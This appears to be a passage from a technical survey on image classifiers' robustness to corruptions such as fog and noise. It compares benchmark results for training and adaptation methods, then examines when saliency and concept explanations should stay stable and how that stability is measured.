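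Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the recorded values with a blend of old and new:

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\bar\mu}{\bar\sigma},\qquad \bar\mu=\frac{N\mu_s+n\mu_t}{N+n},\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{N\sigma_s^2+n\sigma_t^2}{N+n}$$

The layer rescales the response $z$ to $\hat z$. The average $\mu_s$ and spread $\sigma_s$ come from the clean training images, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ come from $n$ corrupted test images. $N$ sets how much weight the clean-image values keep. With $N=0$, the layer uses only the values from the corrupted images.

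Suppose a channel's responses average 2 on clean images, with a standard deviation of 1, and fog lowers these figures to 1 and 0.5. A response of 1.5 in fog is strong, one standard deviation above the foggy average. If the layer normalizes it with the clean statistics, the result is −0.5, which looks like a weak response. Using the foggy statistics gives +1, the same as a response of 3 on a clean image.

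The step uses no labels and does not change the network's learned weights. It lowered a standard ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 62.2% when the network could use all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity. With only eight images, the mCE was 65.0%. The step also lowered an AugMix network's mCE from 65.3% to 51.0%, so the two methods must partly fix different problems. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently proposed the same technique.

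This is also the simple adjustment that helped the AugMix ResNeXt-29 on CIFAR-100-C, mainly with contrast, pixelation and noise other than impulse noise.

Recomputing the statistics only works if many test images share a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C, recomputing reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A traffic camera in an hour of fog meets this condition, unlike a website that receives photographs from strangers. They argue that benchmark papers should report scores with and without this adaptation, which seems sensible because the two scores describe different uses of the same network.

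Their result also suggests why networks fail on corrupted images. If a change of scale recovers that many correct answers, the information the network uses must often still be present, but at the wrong strength.

### Corruptions unlike the old ones

Leaving the test corruptions out of training may not be enough to test robustness to new changes if some training images look much like the corrupted ones. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports that a network trained on shifted images did well on motion blur, although its training included no blur. AugMix-style mixing overlays several shifted copies of an image, and the result looks like blur.

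To measure such similarity, they took a network with ordinary training and used the output of its last hidden layer, a list of numbers that describes an image. For an image change $t$, they computed the average shift in that description:

$$f(t)=\text{average over images of }\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Two changes are similar if they shift the description by about the same amount in the same direction, even if their programs have nothing in common. Mintun and colleagues then defined the distance between a training method and a corruption as the distance from the corruption's average shift to the *closest* of 100,000 random alterations that the method can produce:

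$$d=\min_{a}\big\|f(a)-\text{average of }f(c)\big\|$$

They used the closest alteration instead of the average one because of an experiment with impulse noise. A network trained with impulse noise in only a tiny fraction of its images handled that noise almost as well as a network trained only on images with impulse noise. A broad method that occasionally produces something like the test corruption can therefore be enough to improve performance on it.

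They trained networks with all 512 possible subsets of AugMix's nine operations and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. For twelve of the fifteen corruptions, a smaller distance went with a lower error (a rank correlation above 0.6). Sideways shifts brought the training images closer to motion blur, and solarising, which inverts the bright pixels, brought them closer to impulse noise. The distance was a poor predictor of error for brightness.

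If similarity explains much of the gain, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns, and kept the ten farthest from the existing set. They adjusted the severities so that a standard network made about as many errors on the new set as on the old one, and they fixed the selection before testing any special training method. They made versions for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, called ImageNet-C̄ and CIFAR-10-C̄ (with a bar over the C), but not for CIFAR-100.

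The table shows the plain average errors of ResNet-50 networks, and the gains are the differences from standard training. Stylised training repaints photographs in the style of artworks. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square patch of the image. DeepAugment randomly disturbs the inner workings of an image-processing network, then passes each training image through it to produce strange but recognisable copies.

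| Training | Error, ImageNet-C (%) | Error, ImageNet-C̄ (%) | Gain on the old set (points) | Gain on the new set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
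| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every gain was smaller on the new set than on the old one. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix's gain on the new set was 60% of its ImageNet-C gain, while Patch Gaussian's was about an eighth. On CIFAR-10, AugMix lowered the error by 15.9 points on the old set and 11.1 on the new one, while Patch Gaussian lowered it by 10.0 and 3.3.

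The remaining gains are uneven. Much of the improvement on ImageNet-C̄ came from "blue noise", which resembles impulse noise and arguably shouldn't have counted as dissimilar to the original corruptions. Without blue noise and the checkerboards, the error is 57.4% for standard training, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix. No method helped much with inverse sparkles, where the lowest error was 74.3%.

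Mintun and colleagues tested whether the new set is simply harder for good networks, using five networks that owe their robustness mainly to their design or training data. Four did better or about equally well on the new set, and the fifth had an error only 1.1 points higher. This supports similarity as the main cause of the shrinkage. Some of it may also come from selection, because researchers tune and publish methods that happen to do well on ImageNet-C.

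Newer work shows the same pattern. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that examines the filters in a network's first layers early in training. It keeps the half that respond most similarly to an image and its altered version, and replaces the rest with flipped and shuffled copies of that half. Adding this method to AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8% to 68.1%, but raised it slightly on ImageNet-C̄, from 74.8% to 75.4%.

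Their results were more encouraging for a modern training recipe with stronger augmentation and better optimisation. It reduced the ResNet-50's error from 76.7% to 66.5% on ImageNet-C and from 79.4% to 66.1% on ImageNet-C̄, so the gain was larger on the unfamiliar corruptions.

### Photographs that nobody altered

Sparkles and checkerboards are still computer-made. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether corruption robustness carries over to ordinary photographs that differ from the training set. They ran 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. Their natural test sets included ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

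Taori and colleagues' measure, effective robustness, has the same purpose as relative mCE, to separate robustness from general accuracy, but it compares each network with a trend among standard ones:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the network's accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy expected of a standard network with the same $\mathrm{acc}_1$, based on a trend line through 78 such networks. For example, if standard networks with 76% accuracy on ImageNet get 63% on ImageNetV2, a new network that gets 76% and 65% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

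Across the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. Few networks rose far above the trend on ImageNetV2, and most that did had trained on much more data. The highest effective robustness that Taori and colleagues single out on natural collections of this kind was 2.1 points.

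Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, set out to rebut an early version of this work. They collected four new test sets and found that training on altered images helped on two of them:

| Test set | Standard ResNet-50 (%) | AugMix (%) | DeepAugment + AugMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R: paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions (error) | 63.9 | 58.9 | 53.2 |
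| Real Blurry Images: 1,000 blurred photographs from Flickr (error) | 58.7 | 54.4 | 51.7 |
| StoreFronts: shops in France, after training on North American ones (error) | 56.7 | 55.4 | – |
| DeepFashion Remixed: clothes at new sizes, angles and zooms (average precision, higher is better) | 55.1 | 57.3 | – |

The blurred photographs are the closest match to the benchmark. Of the 36 possible pairs among nine of the networks, 33 are in the same order on real blur as on ImageNet-C's four simulated blurs. This is strong agreement, although with 1,000 photographs a difference of about a point between two networks means little. The size of the gain carried over less well than the ranking. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 20 points on simulated blur and by 7 on real blur.

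On the shopfronts, the error roughly doubled between North America and France with every training method, and DeepAugment alone made it slightly worse (59.1%). On the clothes, AugMix helped about as much on ordinary test images as on the shifted ones, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

The two papers disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R and found that combining DeepAugment and AugMix gave 11.2 points of effective robustness there. They say their finding concerns the average over many corruptions and that individual corruptions may predict more. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports that no method helped on every test set. Both papers recommend testing on several kinds of change.

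Much of the remaining conflict comes from the choice of photographs. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary pictures, so there is little reason to expect resistance to noise or blur to help. Schneider and colleagues' experiments support this reading, since new batch-normalisation statistics did not help on ImageNetV2, where the images had no systematic change to correct. The images in ImageNet-R have changed textures and those in Real Blurry Images have lost detail, and training on altered images prepares a network for both. Mintun and colleagues similarly suggest that robustness carries over to real changes that look like the simulated ones.

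However, *The Many Faces of Robustness* overstates its results when it calls them a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, because blur is the only one of the fifteen corruptions for which it tests a real counterpart.

Yang and colleagues' method helped much less in real bad weather than on simulated corruptions. They tested it on street scenes, where a network must label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions, in per cent. Across the six networks they tested on both kinds of image, the method raised the score by about 4.1 points on simulated corruptions, but by only 0.9 on real pictures taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Mask2Former, which gained most on simulated corruptions, improved by 6.3 points there but lost 0.2 in real bad weather.

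### Recent scores and how to read them

The following scores cover fixed networks, adapted networks and networks with extra training data. They don't form a ranking, because the protocols differ.

| Network and method | Score | Protocol | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-29, AugMix | 34.9% error | CIFAR-100-C, all 75 conditions, fixed network | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2019 |
| Same type of network, AugMix, adapted | 32.5% error | CIFAR-100-C, severity 5 only | *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, 2022 |
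| Network trained with rounds of Gaussian noise | 46.3% error | CIFAR-100-C, average over fifteen types | Wiemann and colleagues, 2026 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe, Suppress and Diversify | 61.5% mCE | ImageNet-C, fixed network | Yang and colleagues, 2026 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe, Suppress and Diversify | 50.7% mCE | ImageNet-C, fixed network | Yang and colleagues, 2026 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram pictures (largest version) | 45.7% mCE | ImageNet-C, fixed network, extra training data | Schneider and colleagues, 2020 |
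| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment + AugMix | 44.5% mCE | ImageNet-C, fixed network | *The Many Faces of Robustness*, 2020 |
| Same network, new batch-normalisation statistics | 38.0% mCE | ImageNet-C, adapted to thousands of test images | Schneider and colleagues, 2020 |
| Robust mean teacher with Suppress and Diversify | 44.2% accuracy | ImageNet-C, severity 5 only, adapted continuously | Yang and colleagues, 2026 |

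A newer network isn't necessarily more robust. ConvNeXt-base, a 2022 design trained with the modern recipe alone, correctly classifies 84.0% of clean ImageNet images, compared with about 80% for the ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. But the ResNeXt-101 has the lower mCE (44.5% against 53.6%). It was trained specifically to handle corruption, so some of that lead would probably disappear on different kinds of corruption.

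The last row of the table looks poor only because it covers just severity 5. Yang and colleagues replace only the batch-normalisation statistics and report 31.5% accuracy at severity 5, while Schneider and colleagues report 50.7% for the same technique over all severities.

Yang and colleagues tested eight adaptation methods in this way. Some do more than compute new statistics. Tent, for instance, also adjusts a few of the network's weights to make its predictions more confident. Accuracy ranged from 31.5% to 42.2%, and starting from a network trained with Suppress and Diversify raised it for all eight methods, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. As with AugMix, the gains from better training and adaptation add up.

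### Has the training data already shown the corruptions?

Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule against training on the test corruptions is easy to follow with CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, but almost impossible to check for a network trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. This is because people upload blurred, dark, snowy and heavily compressed photographs, and Instagram offers filters that change brightness and contrast.

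A higher score on ImageNet-R may not mean that a network handles new kinds of images better. Training on roughly a billion Instagram pictures cut a ResNeXt-101's error there from 57.5% to 24.2%, while pretraining a ResNet-50 on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 14 million images, lowered its error by only 1.1 points. *The Many Faces of Robustness* notes that Instagram is full of drawings, toys and other renditions, which ImageNet's makers deliberately excluded. Without examining the Instagram pictures, we can't tell whether ImageNet-R was a new kind of image for the ResNeXt-101.

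The same doubt applies to corruptions. Instagram training lowered the ResNeXt-101's mCE on ImageNet-C from 66.7% to 51.7%. Corruption error fell by 25 points for contrast and 21 for pixelation, but by only 7 for glass blur and elastic distortion and 8 for zoom blur. These differences would fit if the network had already seen some of the corruptions in training, because washed-out and low-resolution pictures are common online, while pictures with randomly shuffled or locally stretched pixels are rare. Impulse noise doesn't fit this explanation, because it is also rare in web photographs and its corruption error fell by 20 points.

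Schneider and colleagues found another sign that Instagram-trained networks may already be familiar with the corruptions. Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics lowered the mCE of the ImageNet-trained ResNeXt-101 by 9.9 points, but it lowered that of the Instagram-trained version by only 0.1 and raised that of a larger Instagram-trained network by 1.6. Corrupted images apparently did not shift the Instagram-trained networks' internal responses in a way that rescaling could correct. Training on similar images would have that effect, but training on a very large and varied set of clean images might too.

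Mintun and colleagues' new corruptions offer some evidence of real generalisation. The Instagram-trained network had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C̄, which includes checkerboards and wave patterns. Some Instagram photographs have sparkle effects, but probably few have a checkerboard of missing squares.

Exposure to the web doesn't make a model immune either: CLIP still lost accuracy under Gaussian noise in Zaigrajew and colleagues' tests.

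A direct test would be to remove the corrupted pictures from a web-scale training set, retrain the model and compare the two versions. Until someone does this, a web-trained model's score on CIFAR-100-C or ImageNet-C is good evidence of how well it handles those fifteen corruptions, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle a corruption it has never seen.

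## How can a prediction hold while its explanation changes?

A class label contains very little information about how a network arrived at it. CIFAR-100 has only 100 labels, and many combinations of internal values lead to the same label. A corruption can move a network from one combination to another without changing the label. It can also change the label while the explanation stays the same.

### One label, many routes

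Take a small concept bottleneck model that decides whether a picture shows a fox. It scores four concepts (fur, ears, tail and colour), gives each a weight of 1, and answers "fox" if the total is above 1.5. A concept counts as active if its score is above 0.5. The table shows two photographs, each before and after a corruption:

| Image | Fur | Ears | Tail | Colour | Total | Answer | Active concepts |
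|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | fox | fur, ears |
| A, corrupted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | fox | tail, colour |
| B, clean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | fox | fur, ears |
| B, corrupted | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | not a fox | fur, ears |

When photograph A is corrupted, the model gives the same answer with the same total, but none of the same concepts are active. When photograph B is corrupted, the active concepts stay the same but the answer changes. Corruption accuracy would reflect only the failure on B, while comparing the active concepts would reveal only the change on A.

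Photograph A is an extreme case, since few corruptions erase the fur and ears and reveal a tail. But many smaller changes to the concepts also leave the label the same. If each concept is simply present or absent, there are 16 combinations, and the 11 with at least two concepts all produce the label "fox". An unchanged label therefore rules out only the other five.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about two-class classifiers, where even random reasoning would give the same answer half the time. With 100 classes, random answers would agree only about 1% of the time, so an unchanged CIFAR-100 label is stronger evidence, but it still doesn't show whether the model recognised a fox by its ears or its tail.

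### When attributions have to change

Some explanation methods give each input feature, such as a pixel or region, a number called its attribution. For one family of these methods, there is a mathematical link between the attributions and the output. The best-known member is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is:

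$$S_j=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\big(v(T\cup\{j\})-v(T)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $p$ features, and $T$ is any group of them that leaves out $j$. The value $v(T)$ is the model's expected output given only the features in $T$, minus a baseline, the model's average output over all inputs. The formula is a weighted average of the change in expected output from adding $j$ to each possible group $T$.

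Shapley values always add up to the output minus the baseline:

$$\sum_{j}S_j(x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) use this sum to prove that two inputs with different outputs must differ in at least one attribution. Because the baseline is the same for every input, identical attributions would add up to identical outputs.

The converse is false, as their counterexample shows. Let $f=x_1+x_2$, and suppose that in the training data $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. The averages are 0.5 and 1.5, so the baseline is 2. In this simple model, each attribution is the feature's distance from its average:

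| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Output | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | +1 | −1 |

The output stays at 2 because the changes in the two attributions cancel. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, ran this example with 50,000 samples, swapping the ranges of the two features. A standard statistical test detected a difference between the old and new attributions but not between the old and new predictions.

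The sum also sets a minimum for how much the attributions change. If the output falls by 0.3, the changes in the attributions must add up to −0.3. It sets no maximum, since large gains and losses can cancel.

This result covers a single numerical output and its raw attributions, but corruption tests often compare something else, such as the class label. The label is the class with the highest score, while the attributions usually explain the score of one class. Suppose fog leaves the score for "fox" at 2.0, with the same attributions, and raises the score for "raccoon" from 1.9 to 2.1. The label changes to "raccoon" even though the explanation of the fox score stays the same. A researcher could explain the winning class each time, but would then be comparing attributions for two different outputs, which the proof doesn't cover.

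Rescaling a saliency map can also hide a change. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) divides every map by its total, so that only the relative importance of the pixels counts. If two regions have attributions of 0.6 and 0.2, the rescaled map gives them 75% and 25%. If a corruption halves both attributions, the output moves much closer to the baseline, but the rescaled map stays the same.

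Yes-or-no concept sets lose even more information. For photograph B, the scores for fur and ears fell from 0.9 to 0.6, which changed the prediction, but both concepts stayed in the set because their scores were still above the 0.5 cut-off.

### How a gradient map can change when the output barely does

Many saliency maps use the gradient, which measures how fast the class score would rise or fall if a given pixel became very slightly brighter. Gradients don't have to add up to the output, and they describe only the effect of very small changes to an image. They can therefore change a lot while the score barely changes.

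The following function of one pixel value $x$ combines a steady rise with a small, rapid ripple:

$$f(x)=0.5x+0.01\sin(100x),\qquad f'(x)=0.5+\cos(100x)$$

| Pixel value | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.5 |
| 0.031 | 0.016 | −0.5 |
| 0.047 | 0.014 | 0.5 |
| 0.063 | 0.031 | 1.5 |

As the pixel value goes from 0 to 0.031, the output rises by only 0.016, but the slope falls from 1.5 to −0.5. A gradient map would mark the pixel as strong evidence for the class at the first value and as weaker evidence against it at the second. The ripple causes this entire change in slope, though it never moves the output by more than 0.01. A step of 0.031 is about eight of the 256 brightness levels, which is roughly how much the mildest Gaussian noise in the CIFAR files changes a pixel on average.

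How far the slope can swing depends on the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope itself changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit for a one-layer model $f(x)=g(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $g$ is a smooth function:

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\le \max|g''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

Between images $x$ and $x'$, the gradient map can change by at most the product of the largest curvature, the squared size of the weights and the distance between the images. The ripple function has a weight of 1 and a maximum curvature of 100, so its slope can change by at most 3.1 over a step of 0.031. The actual change was 2. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same for every image.

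With more than one pixel, the gradient can also change direction. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) explain this geometrically in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. All the images with a given score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is at right angles to it, pointing toward higher scores. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged, but the gradient turns wherever the surface curves.

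In many networks, the score's contours are straight pieces joined at sharp corners, where the gradient changes direction abruptly. For example, if the score is the larger of two pixel values, changing the pixels from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) leaves the score at 0.51, but the gradient map switches from marking only the first pixel to marking only the second.

Dombrowski and colleagues exploited this weakness by altering images almost invisibly so that a picture of a dog, for example, produced the saliency map of a cat picture. The network's outputs typically changed by only about 0.001. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) shows two nearly identical pictures of a bull mastiff with very different maps. The network gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other.

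Both teams searched for alterations that would change the map, but random changes can have a similar effect. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) added one sample of faint random noise to a photograph in small steps and recorded the slope for a single pixel. The slope fluctuated strongly, although the picture looked the same and the network classified it correctly at every step.

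### Different evidence or a noisy method?

An explanation can change because the model now relies on different evidence, as with photograph A. It can also change because the explanation method is noisy, even though the model still uses the same evidence. In the ripple example, brightening the pixel raises the score at the same overall rate, and only the local slope fluctuates.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a "noisy" gradient map still correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, so the instability comes from the network rather than the method. This is true, but sensitivity to tiny changes is often not what a user wants to know. The slope of −0.5 correctly predicts the effect of a tiny increase in brightness, but it is a poor guide to whether bright pixels generally count for or against the class.

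A gradient can also miss evidence that the model uses. Smilkov and colleagues describe saturation, in which a feature matters a great deal but small changes in it make no difference. Suppose a model recognises beavers only by the tail, and its score equals the strength of the tail signal up to a maximum of 1. In a clear picture, the signal is 1.2, so the score is 1 and the gradient is 0. In a foggy picture, the signal is 0.9, so the score is 0.9 and the gradient is 1. The gradient map is therefore blank for the clear picture and marks the tail in the foggy one, although the model used the tail both times.

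These causes are hard to tell apart in a real network. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of the speckle in gradient maps was meaningless local variation, but they couldn't rule out that the scattered pixels were important to the network's prediction. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the question as open.

Smoothing the explanation can partly test whether local fluctuation caused it to change. SmoothGrad, introduced by Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to an image many times and averages the resulting maps. For the ripple function, averaging over several ripples gives a slope of about 0.5 at every point in the table. If the clean and corrupted maps differ before smoothing but not after, local fluctuation is the likely cause. Dombrowski and colleagues found that smoothing largely restored the original maps of their manipulated images.

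Smoothing can also hide a real change. Suppose the score is the larger of two pixel values, and the smoothing adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before averaging. The smoothed map gives the two pixels about 56% and 44% of the importance at (0.51, 0.49), and 44% and 56% at (0.49, 0.51). These maps look alike, although the model switched from one pixel to the other.

A network's internal values can change even when its prediction doesn't. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022), Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues trained a small network to separate two classes of points, then moved some of the points slightly. The predicted class stayed the same, but for some of the moved points, the network's internal values were much closer to those typical of the other class. They argue that an explanation should change in such cases, and propose judging how much it changes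 against how much the internal values change.

However, a shift in the internal values is only a hint that the network is relying on different evidence. Fog may weaken all its responses to a fox's ears and fur without making it rely on anything else. Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics on corrupted images improves accuracy, which suggests that corruptions often have a similar effect.

In a concept bottleneck model, the final step is easier to check because its only inputs are the concept scores. If they change a lot, the basis of the final decision has changed. But a change in the set of active concepts can still be trivial. With a cutoff of 0.5, "tail" drops out of the set if its score falls from 0.51 to 0.49, a change of only 0.02. The concept scores also come from a network that takes pixels as input, so a streak of frost may produce a high "tail" score. The final step then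 uses that score even though the picture shows no tail.

### When a change is correct

Many researchers treat stability as a requirement for a good explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that similar inputs should have similar explanations, and *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes stability under small changes its first axiom. Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, expect the important pixels to stay on the same part of the object as long as the true class doesn't change. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which tests concept explanations on CIFAR-100-C, calls explanations unreliable if they change inconsistently under harmless alterations, even when the predictions stay correct.

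Ghorbani and colleagues give the practical example of a doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. If two scans look identical and a model classifies both as malignant, but the maps mark different places, the doctor can't rely on either map.

The main objection to expecting stable explanations is that an explanation should describe what the model did, and the model may have used different features on the corrupted image. Suppose a classifier recognises a fox by the texture of its fur. Strong defocus blur removes most of that texture, so if the classifier still predicts "fox", it probably used the outline or the colour. A faithful explanation map should then move away from the fur texture. It is also easy to make a method perfectly stable without making it faithful, for example by having it mark the centre of every picture.

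Ju and colleagues tested whether a model can change the evidence it uses while keeping its answer. They built a two-part text classifier instead of using an ordinary explanation method, because the reliability of those methods was in dispute. The first part selects about 20% of the words in a film review. The second decides from those words alone whether the review is positive, so the selected words include everything the decision could use.

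They then replaced some words with near-synonyms, searching for replacements that kept the answer but changed the selection as much as possible. When they replaced up to 10% of the words, 31.8% of the reviews had a version whose selection shared no words with the original selection, even counting synonyms as the same word. When they replaced up to 20%, 50.5% did.

This shows that the same answer can rest on completely different evidence, but not how often that happens under ordinary corruptions. The search was for the worst case, whereas fog and noise are not chosen to target the model. The model also selects only about two words from a ten-word sentence, so changing both removes all overlap.

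It follows that a change in an explanation is not a fault in itself. The verdict depends on whether the model's evidence changed too:

| Model's evidence | Explanation | Explanation stability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Changed | Low | The explanation method is at fault |
| Changed | Same | High | The explanation method is at fault, because it hides the change |
| Changed | Changed | Low | The explanation may be right, and the model may or may not be at fault |

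Explanation stability is low in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own. A method that fails to show a real change still scores well on it.

Even when the explanation is right, the model may have a problem. If a classifier stops using a beaver's tail that is still clearly visible through the fog, it has a weakness that its correct answer hides. The case for demanding stable explanations is therefore much stronger at the low severities of CIFAR-100-C than at the high ones, because more of the original evidence is still in the picture. A large change in the explanation is suspicious under brightness at severity 1, which removes almost nothing, while some change is expected under pixelation at severity 5, which removes real detail.

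How stable an explanation should be also depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise. An engineer debugging the classifier needs an explanation that includes the noise, even if that makes the explanation unstable. Someone who wants to learn what distinguishes one animal from another is better served by an explanation limited to the features the classifier uses consistently.

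Ju and colleagues suggest two ways to make a changed explanation easier to interpret. One is to leave out low-confidence predictions, because the model's reasoning is more erratic for them. The other is to test explanation methods on more robust models, such as adversarially trained ones, whose reasoning should vary less between similar inputs.

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made gradient maps more stable under Gaussian noise, but that the maps changed more relative to the change in the network's output. This higher ratio may partly reflect smaller changes in the output, which would raise it even if the maps changed by the same amount.

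## How is the stability of an explanation measured?

Researchers measure explanation stability by comparing the explanation for a clean image with the one for its corrupted version. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues note in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* that the field has no standard measure for this comparison. The same two explanations can look almost identical by one measure and unrelated by another.

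### Comparing two saliency maps

Let $a_i$ be the score of pixel $i$ in the clean image's map and $b_i$ its score in the corrupted image's map, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. The common measures are:

$$\text{Pearson correlation}=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap}=\frac{|T_k(a)\cap T_k(b)|}{k},\qquad \text{distance}=\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

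$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\bar a\bar b+c_1)(2s_{ab}+c_2)}{(\bar a^2+\bar b^2+c_1)(s_a^2+s_b^2+c_2)}$$

Pearson correlation is 1 when the scores in the two maps rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they are unrelated. Rank correlation applies the same formula to the pixels' ranks instead of their scores. $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the average, the spread ($s_a$, $s_b$) and the joint variation ($s_{ab}$) of the scores inside a small window, then averages the result over all windows. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero.

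A row of five pixels shows how the measures differ. Its clean map is (8, 4, 2, 1, 0). SSIM is computed over the whole row as one window, with its constants left out.

| Corrupted map | Pearson | Rank | Top-2 overlap | SSIM | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores halved (4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 4.6 |
| Top two swapped (4, 8, 2, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 5.7 |
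| Third and fifth swapped (8, 4, 0, 1, 2) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 2.8 |
| Moved one pixel to the right (0, 8, 4, 2, 1) | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.5 | −0.08 | 9.3 |

Both correlations and the top-2 overlap are unaffected by the overall strength of a map, so halving every score leaves them at 1. Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few highest scores. Rank correlation gives a swap among faint pixels as much weight as one among bright pixels, which is a drawback in a real map, where most pixels are faint and their order may be arbitrary. Top-$k$ overlap doesn't depend on the order inside the top group or on anything below it.

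SSIM can overstate the similarity of sparse maps, which mark only a few pixels, because it counts a window that is blank in both maps as a perfect match. If 90% of the windows are blank in both maps and the rest have nothing in common, SSIM is still about 0.90. This may explain part of the increase in stability that Bhusal and colleagues measured with SSIM after adversarial training, which also made the maps sparser.

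None of these measures gives much credit for a near miss. Repetto and colleagues therefore propose an agreement score. They average each map over 3-by-3 squares, rescale it so that its scores add up to 1, and compute:

$$\rho=1-\mathrm{JSD}(D_a\,\|\,D_b)$$

$D_a$ and $D_b$ are the smoothed, rescaled maps. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If each map marks a single pixel and the two pixels are neighbours, smoothing raises $\rho$ from 0 to 0.67, because each map then covers nine pixels and shares six of them with the other. But smoothing also prevents $\rho$ from detecting a real move from one small detail to the one beside it, which in a 32-by-32 image may be a different part of the animal.

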